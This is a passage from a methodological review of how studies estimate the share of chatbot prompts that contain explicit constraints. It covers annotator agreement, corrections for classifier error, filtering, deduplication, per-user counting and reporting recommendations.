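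Another approach is to pool everyone's items and record whether each annotator included each one. *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding* (2022) does this with text segments from how-to guides, then calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators. This works badly for Ana and Ben because the pool contains no constraint that both left out. After splitting Ben's compound items, the pool has six constraints, of which Ana included five and Ben all six. They agree on five out of six, but chance agreement is also 5/6, so kappa is 0. With more annotators, the pool would include some items that neither member of a given pair had listed.

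Matching by position in the prompt raises a similar problem. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023), many annotations failed to match because annotators had included slightly different words. The paper adds a relaxed measure that requires only one word or word piece in common for each marked span. This measure would be too loose for constraints. If Ben marked the whole last sentence of the bakery prompt, his one span would match Ana's word limit, her ban on hashtags and her opening time.

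Measured agreement also depends on how checklist items are matched. *RubricRAG* compares model-written and human-written checklists both by word overlap and with a model as judge. Lists generated without examples to imitate scored consistently low on word overlap but moderately with the judge. Some of that difference probably comes from paraphrases, which word overlap treats as mismatches.

### Human lists and model lists

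RealInstruct and RubricBench both compare model lists with human ones. RealInstruct corrected 42.4% of GPT-4's lists but made as few edits as possible, so many of the unchanged lists may still differ from what a person would have written from scratch. RubricBench's annotators wrote their own lists, which allows more disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the differences between the lists affect human judges. Two annotators chose the better of two answers for 100 RubricBench prompts. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written lists but only 61.0% with lists written by Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0% with the same change in lists. Since people also did badly with the generated lists, the low accuracy probably comes mainly from the lists rather than the judges.

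The extractor in *Lost in Context Compaction* did better, at least on recall. In WildChat conversations, it retained 95.3% of constraints on the output and 94.7% of preferences, but only 82.7% of constraints on actions. Retention doesn't measure how many constraints an extractor makes up, though this extractor has to quote the user's message for each one.

Gui's study suggests that people, too, find it easier to check a list of constraints than to write one. The verifier accepted 90.4% of the listed constraints as real, but three annotators who searched 100 cases themselves found only 64%, 68% and 70% of the constraints in the reference. Explicit constraints should be easier to find because the user has written them down. Still, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many of the same constraints a second person would list independently. None of the studies of logged prompts reports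 how much two people's independent lists overlap.

### How the base rate affects kappa

Kappa can be hard to compare across studies because it depends on the base rate, or how often each label occurs. Gui had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, judge whether an answer identified each constraint on the reference list. In one condition, the answering model had to find the constraints itself. In another, it received them in its prompt, so both judges marked nearly all of them as found.

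| Condition | Raw agreement | Chance agreement implied by kappa | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 82.6% | About 52% | 0.638 |
| Constraints supplied | 91.0% | About 83% | 0.456 |

The judges agreed more often when the constraints were supplied, but kappa was lower because chance agreement was much higher. When DeepSeek-V4-flash replaced GPT-4o as a judge, kappa for this condition fell to 0.267, though raw agreement stayed above 90%.

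Gui attributes the low kappa values to the base rate and considers the raw agreement excellent. Based on the published rates, Claude marked about 245 of the 3,104 constraints as not found and DeepSeek marked about 90, with only around 50 in common. The judges agree that failures are rare but mostly disagree about which answers failed, so the low kappa matters for anyone who wants to study the failures.

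The same effect would apply to detection. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of prompts correctly and make independent mistakes. They would agree on 82% of prompts, regardless of how many prompts had constraints. But their kappa would be 0.64 if half the prompts had constraints, 0.60 at RealInstruct's higher estimate of 30%, and 0.45 at its lower estimate of 13%. A study that checks its annotators on a balanced sample can therefore report a higher kappa than one that samples the log at random, even if the annotators are equally good.

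### Models in place of people

Many projects, including those by Canaverde and colleagues and the ReCCRE team, use agreement between models because human labels are expensive. However, models can share the same mistakes.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of evaluation checklists, cites a finding that lists from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. Agreement between two runs of the same decomposer would therefore tend to overstate how reproducible a count is.

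A model can be a reasonable substitute for human annotators when judging answers. GPT-4-Turbo came close to the weaker crowdworkers in EvalJudge, and the judge in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* agreed with experts at 0.82, though the experts agreed with each other at 0.94. The evidence on whether models can assess constraint lists is mixed. In *CIFE*, a model's ratings of constraint quality agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other. But those figures combine atomicity with relevance and objectivity, so a weakness in one of the three could go unnoticed.

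In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, manual raters and GPT-4o differed most on atomicity. The manual raters gave checklists from the direct method 68.0%, while GPT-4o gave them 98.6%. The paper attributes such gaps partly to the manual raters and GPT-4o scoring different samples.

The difference in samples can't explain the whole gap, because the 50 prompts that people rated are among the 500 that GPT-4o rated. If every list counts equally, GPT-4o's average of 98.6% is equivalent to seven of the 500 lists failing. Even if all seven were among the 50, GPT-4o's average for those 50 would be 86%, still 18 points above the manual score. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o to check a decomposition could therefore miss items that combine several constraints and undercount the constraints in each prompt.

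## How the choices change the reported share

Two teams can agree on a definition, train their annotators well and still publish prevalence figures that differ by a factor of two. The figure also depends on the classifier's errors and on which prompts each team excludes, how it handles duplicates, which log it searches and how much of each conversation it reads.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

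Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The flagged share is the share of all prompts that the classifier labels "yes". Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of prompts with a constraint that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of prompts without a constraint that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for labels from language models. If $\pi$ is the true share, then

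$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction.

RealInstruct's classifier flagged 44% of prompts, and Ferraz and colleagues put the true share at 30%. They report neither error rate, but an illustrative sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 76% would explain the gap. The classifier would correctly flag 0.90 × 30% = 27% of all prompts and wrongly flag 0.24 × 70% = 17%, for a total of 44%. Working back from 44% with the same rates gives (0.44 − 0.24) / (0.90 − 0.24), or 30%. But with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 63%, a true share of 13%, the lower reading of the paper, would also produce 44%, so the flagged share alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

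False flags do the most damage when constraints are rare, because there are more unconstrained prompts to get wrong. With the same illustrative rates:

| True share | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 83% |

This classifier would report a share of 24% for a log with no constraints. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect classifiers in general overstate low shares and understate high ones. The classifier's error rates determine the share at which overstatement changes to understatement.

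Near that point, false positives and false negatives largely cancel. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which searches add-on skills for AI agents for security flaws, reports a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% on 200 hand-checked skills. The correction raises the share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

Correcting the flagged share with precision and recall gives the same result as this formula if all three are measured on the same prompts. Precision doesn't transfer well to another log, though, because it depends on how common constraints are. The illustrative classifier has a precision of 62% when 30% of prompts contain a constraint but 29% when 10% do, even though its error rates on prompts with and without constraints are the same in both cases.

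The error rates also have to be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automatic checks on transaction agents, measures recall (about 0.2) on patterns of defects but the flagged share on conversation turns, so it presents its corrected figure only as a rough illustration. The same mismatch can occur with constraints. Suppose a classifier detects each constraint with a probability of 50%, independently, and never raises a false flag. It will flag 87.5% of the prompts that have three constraints. If every constrained prompt has three and 30% of all prompts are flagged, the true share of constrained prompts is about 34%. Correcting with the 50% rate for single constraints would give 60%.

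### How many prompts people have to label

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when this divisor is small. The illustrative classifier's divisor is 0.66, which is not especially small, but modest errors in the specificity estimate still change the corrected share. A flagged share of 44% would mean a true share of 23% if the specificity were 70% rather than 76%, and 36% if it were 82%.

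The error rates come from a sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Suppose the log is very large, the true share is 30%, and people label 200 prompts drawn at random from it. There are at least three ways to use those labels:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Ignore the classifier and report the share in the 200 labels | ±6.4 points |
| Correct the flagged share with the formula | ±8.3 points |
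| PPI++ | ±5.0 points |

In this case the formula does worse than using the labels alone. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the formula's margin would shrink to about 3.4 points, smaller than the margin from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out more generally when a corrected model estimate is more reliable than a purely human one.

PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the classifier to adjust for an unlucky sample:

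$$\text{estimate} = \text{human share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged share in log} - \text{flagged share in sample})$$

Suppose people find constraints in 28% of the sample, and the classifier flags 41% of the sample but 44% of the log. The sample probably contains too few constrained prompts, so the estimate is raised by the 3-point difference times a weight $\lambda$, which is chosen to make the margin of error small. With $\lambda$ at about 0.56, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

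PPI++ needs human labels from the log being measured, but the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse error rates from another dataset. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if constraints are more common in one dataset than the other. This requires the classifier to have the same error rates on both. A classifier tested on single-sentence requests may well have a different specificity on 2,000-word templates.

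### Correcting the 10.8% in WildStories

The story filter of Deshmukh and colleagues flagged 10.8% of the prompts it read. On 100 hand-labelled prompts it had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.78, which would put the true share at about 8.4%. The uncertainty depends on how the team drew the 100 prompts, which the paper doesn't fully explain. Two designs fit the published figures:

| | Random sample | Half flagged, half rejected |
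|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts that were stories | 7 of 9 | 39 of 50 |
| Rejected prompts that were stories | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Corrected share | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Rough range | 5% to 14% | 7% to 16% |

Each range combines the ends of two 95% intervals, one for the flagged prompts and one for the rejected prompts, so it is somewhat too wide. The upper ends are high because the filter may still miss stories despite perfect recall in a small sample. Finding no stories among 91 rejected prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%, and WildStories has about eight rejected prompts for every flagged one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles this problem by simulating 200,000 plausible values for the flagged share and both error rates, rather than assuming that an observed sensitivity of 100% is the true value.

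The design matters even more for anyone who uses the Rogan–Gladen formula directly. In the half-and-half sample, the filter wrongly flagged 11 of 61 prompts that weren't stories, a specificity of 82%. With that specificity, the formula gives an impossible true share of −9%. Flagged prompts make up a much larger share of the sample than of the log, which inflates the rate of false flags. Weighting each half by its share of the log raises the specificity to 97%, and the formula gives 8.4% again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample by a known design and weighting it accordingly.

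Weighting can't fix the mismatch between a sample drawn by hashed IP address and a share that counts every prompt.

### What stays in the denominator

Filters change prevalence whenever the prompts they remove have more or fewer constraints than the rest. Each row of the table below applies one more filter to an invented log of 1,000 first messages.

| Messages kept | Number | With a constraint | Share |
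|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| English | 700 | 255 | 36% |
| Also not about code | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| Also not toxic | 400 | 115 | 29% |
| Also self-contained | 350 | 105 | 30% |

The share rises and falls by a few points, and the final 30% happens to be close to the 33% for the whole log. Dividing a count from one row by the total from another can be misleading. For example, the 105 constrained messages remaining in the last row are 30% of that row but only 10.5% of the log.

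A classifier can mix them without anyone noticing. Under RealInstruct's prompt, which WildIFEval reused, a classifier should answer "No" if a request concerns code or isn't self-contained. If a team didn't remove those requests first, a classifier that followed the prompt perfectly would flag 165 of the 700 English messages, or 24%. The true share is 36%, and error rates wouldn't reveal the problem if the annotators followed the same instructions.

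Including toxic prompts considerably raises the share of story requests in WildStories. Story requests make up 5.2% of the prompts that WildChat doesn't label toxic and 21.7% of those it does. WildStories also excludes prompts shorter than 20 words. If none of the 1.3 million excluded English prompts asked for a story, the flagged share of all English prompts would be 7.1% rather than 10.8%. A minimum length would probably also raise the reported share of prompts with constraints.

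### Copies, templates and heavy users

Many WildChat conversations open with text that recurs across the log. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a filter that removes a conversation if its first message contains any run of seven words that occurs more than 100 times in the log. The filter removed about three quarters of the English conversations in the newer part of WildChat-4.8M, reducing them from 1,016,665 to 247,830. It removed just over a third of those in the first release, reducing them from 474,405 to 301,396.

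The filter drops every copy of a repeated text, including the first, so the 247,830 prompts do not include every distinct prompt in the log. The filter may also remove prompts with constraints more often than other prompts. For example, "I want you to act as a" is seven words long and a common way to assign a role, so the filter could drop a prompt that starts with it even if the rest is unique.

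Other clean-up methods leave different numbers of conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a single template appears in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations, and that 384,336 conversations remain after near-duplicates are removed. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash, which SEQUOR also used to remove near-duplicates, and reduced about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

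Counting every copy of a common template can noticeably change the reported share. In a hypothetical log of 500,000 conversations, 81,196 are copies of a template that contains a word limit, and 25% of the others contain some constraint. The share of conversations with a constraint is 37% if every copy is counted and 25% if the template is counted once.

A third option is to count by user, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose one user sends the same constrained prompt 500 times, and 100 other users send five different prompts each. Of the 500 prompts from the other users, 100 contain a constraint, and 40 users wrote those 100.

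| What the share describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Distinct prompts | 101 / 501 | 20% |
| The average user's prompts | (100% + 100 × 20%) / 101 | 21% |
| Users who ever set a constraint | 41 / 101 | 41% |

All four figures are correct. A company that wants to know how often its model has to follow a constraint needs the 60% figure, since the model has to answer the repeated requests too. Someone who wants to know how people usually write prompts would do better with the 21%.

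Real logs are about as uneven as this one. Of the fiction conversations that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat, more than 80% come from 2% of users, so fiction looks much less common when each user counts once. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. These were about 0.2% of addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the total.

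The number of users is an estimate. Gupta and colleagues merged 12,947 addresses into 10,082 likely users by matching similar prompts from the same region, and acknowledge that two people who copied the same template could be counted as one user.

Heavy users also make the margin of error wider than it would be if each prompt came from a different person, because 500 prompts from one person provide little information about anyone else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in comparisons of peer reviews, where many pairs of comments concern the same paper. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times and draws new error rates for the classifier each time. A study of constraints could resample whole users in the same way.

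### Which log, and from when

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) sorted the requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M by the rubric OpenAI used for a report on ChatGPT. Some of the largest differences are in types of request that probably have very different numbers of constraints.

| Request type | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing a supplied text | 10.6% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
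| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Arguments and summaries | 3.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

The first four rows all involve writing and add up to 23.6% for ChatGPT, 28.5% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 28.7% for WildChat. If half of the writing requests and a tenth of all others contained a constraint, the prevalence would be 19% in ChatGPT and 21% in both public logs, so the mix of requests would make little difference to the overall share. It would make more difference to the kinds of constraint, because fiction is at least four times as common in the public logs as in ChatGPT. Filtering out code requests would remove about three times as large a share of LMSYS-Chat-1M as of ChatGPT.

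The calculation assumes that people set constraints equally often for the same type of request, whichever site they use. Visitors who are testing a model may set them more or less often than other users.

The dates sampled can affect the reported share more than the choice of log. Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat's tasks between March 2023 and August 2024. Again assuming that half of text generation requests and a tenth of other requests contain explicit constraints, the share of requests with constraints would have risen from 19% to 32%, even if nobody had changed how they phrase a given request. In Microsoft's Bing Copilot, text generation grew only from 6.1% to 11.6% over six months of 2024.

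Several choices together also affect the reported share of fiction in WildChat, which is 6.0% according to Chang and colleagues, 10.8% according to Deshmukh and colleagues and 34% according to Gupta and colleagues. The studies used different releases, filters and definitions, so their figures don't contradict each other.

### First message, last message or whole conversation

RealInstruct and WildIFEval use only the first message. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, measured how requests build up over a conversation. In his made-up example, a user asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds a $900 limit and a need for Linux, and finally rejects a suggestion and asks which option is better. Neither the first message nor the last includes the budget.

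Tannenbaum, who works at an AI-search company, searched 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset with participants from many countries. All were in English and had at least two user messages. His keyword rules detect nine kinds of cue: price, location, intended user or use, required attributes, time, alternatives, corrections, comparisons, and requests for explanation or evidence. He then compared each conversation's last message with all the earlier ones.

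| | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier message has a kind of cue that the last one lacks | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| The last message adds a new kind of cue | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| The last message has every kind found in the conversation* | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| No single message has every kind* | 32.2% | 24.9% |

*Among conversations with at least one cue.

First messages also often lack kinds of cue that appear later. Among conversations with at least five user messages and at least one cue, the first message contained every kind of cue found in the conversation in only 15.7% of commercial cases and 12.2% of PRISM cases. The first five messages together contained every kind in 71.1% and 83.5% of cases, respectively.

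These results concern completeness, but a conversation counts toward prevalence if it contains at least one constraint. A user who asks for 300 words at the start and a more polite tone later is counted whether or not the later message is read. Reading only first messages therefore lowers the number of constraints found per conversation more reliably than it lowers prevalence. Prevalence does fall when users start with a request that has no constraints and add them all later.

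The choice between counting first messages and counting whole conversations has a larger effect. If each message independently had a 20% chance of containing a constraint, 20% of first messages would contain one, compared with 67% of five-message conversations. Real messages aren't independent, but the share of conversations that contain a constraint will still be at least as high as the share of first messages that do.

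Tannenbaum's rules found a cue in 68% of the commercial conversations and 61% of those in PRISM. These figures don't measure how common constraints are, because the rules count some tasks, such as a request to compare two laptops, and the nine kinds of cue leave out length, tone and format, which narrow definitions rely on. The keywords also produce false matches. For example, "What must I pack for a weekend in Rome?" contains two of his terms, "must" and "weekend".

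### Keyword searches and single types

A keyword search can produce a plausible total even when it selects many of the wrong conversations. Gupta and colleagues searched the English conversations for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", and matched 35% of them. Their model, which had a precision of 97% and a recall of 94% on 300 hand-labelled conversations, found fiction in 34%. But the two sets overlapped by only about half, because the search picked up requests for computer scripts and missed stories that users asked for without using any of the keywords.

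Counting one narrow type of constraint avoids some of these problems. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, report that over 1% of user prompts in WildChat explicitly request more than 2,000 words, but they don't explain how they arrived at that figure. To build a training set, they also used GPT-4o to select prompts that need long answers, checked the selection by hand, and found that more than 95% of the prompts did need them. This check supports the selection's precision but doesn't measure its recall.

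In WildChat, 1% of prompts ask for more than 2,000 words, which fits an estimate of 30% of prompts containing a constraint better than an estimate of 13%. In RealInstruct, 2.7% of constraints concern the number of words, and constrained prompts have about 3.5 constraints each. At those rates, 100 prompts should contain about 2.8 word-count constraints if 30% of prompts are constrained, and about 1.2 if 13% are. Requests for more than 2,000 words would account for nearly all of the 1.2, but people also ask for 100 or 500 words. The comparison is weak evidence, because RealInstruct's prompts come from ShareGPT, and a few templates for long web articles could account for much of WildChat's 1%.

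### What to report with the figure

Most of the uncertainty in published figures comes from missing details that would take a paragraph to supply. A reader who wants to reuse or compare a prevalence figure needs:

- the log, its release and the dates of the conversations
- the unit, such as first messages, all messages, conversations or users
- the number of prompts before and after every filter, and whether the excluded prompts left the denominator or counted as "no"
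- the share with and without repeated prompts, and the rule for deciding that two prompts are the same
- the definition of a constraint, with its verdict on a few borderline prompts
- whether the team removed text that software or a model had written
- the classifier's flagged share before any correction
- sensitivity and specificity for the same unit, as counts (such as 54 of 60) rather than percentages alone
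- how the team drew the hand-labelled sample, how many people labelled each prompt and how well they agreed
- an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates and treats prompts from one user as related
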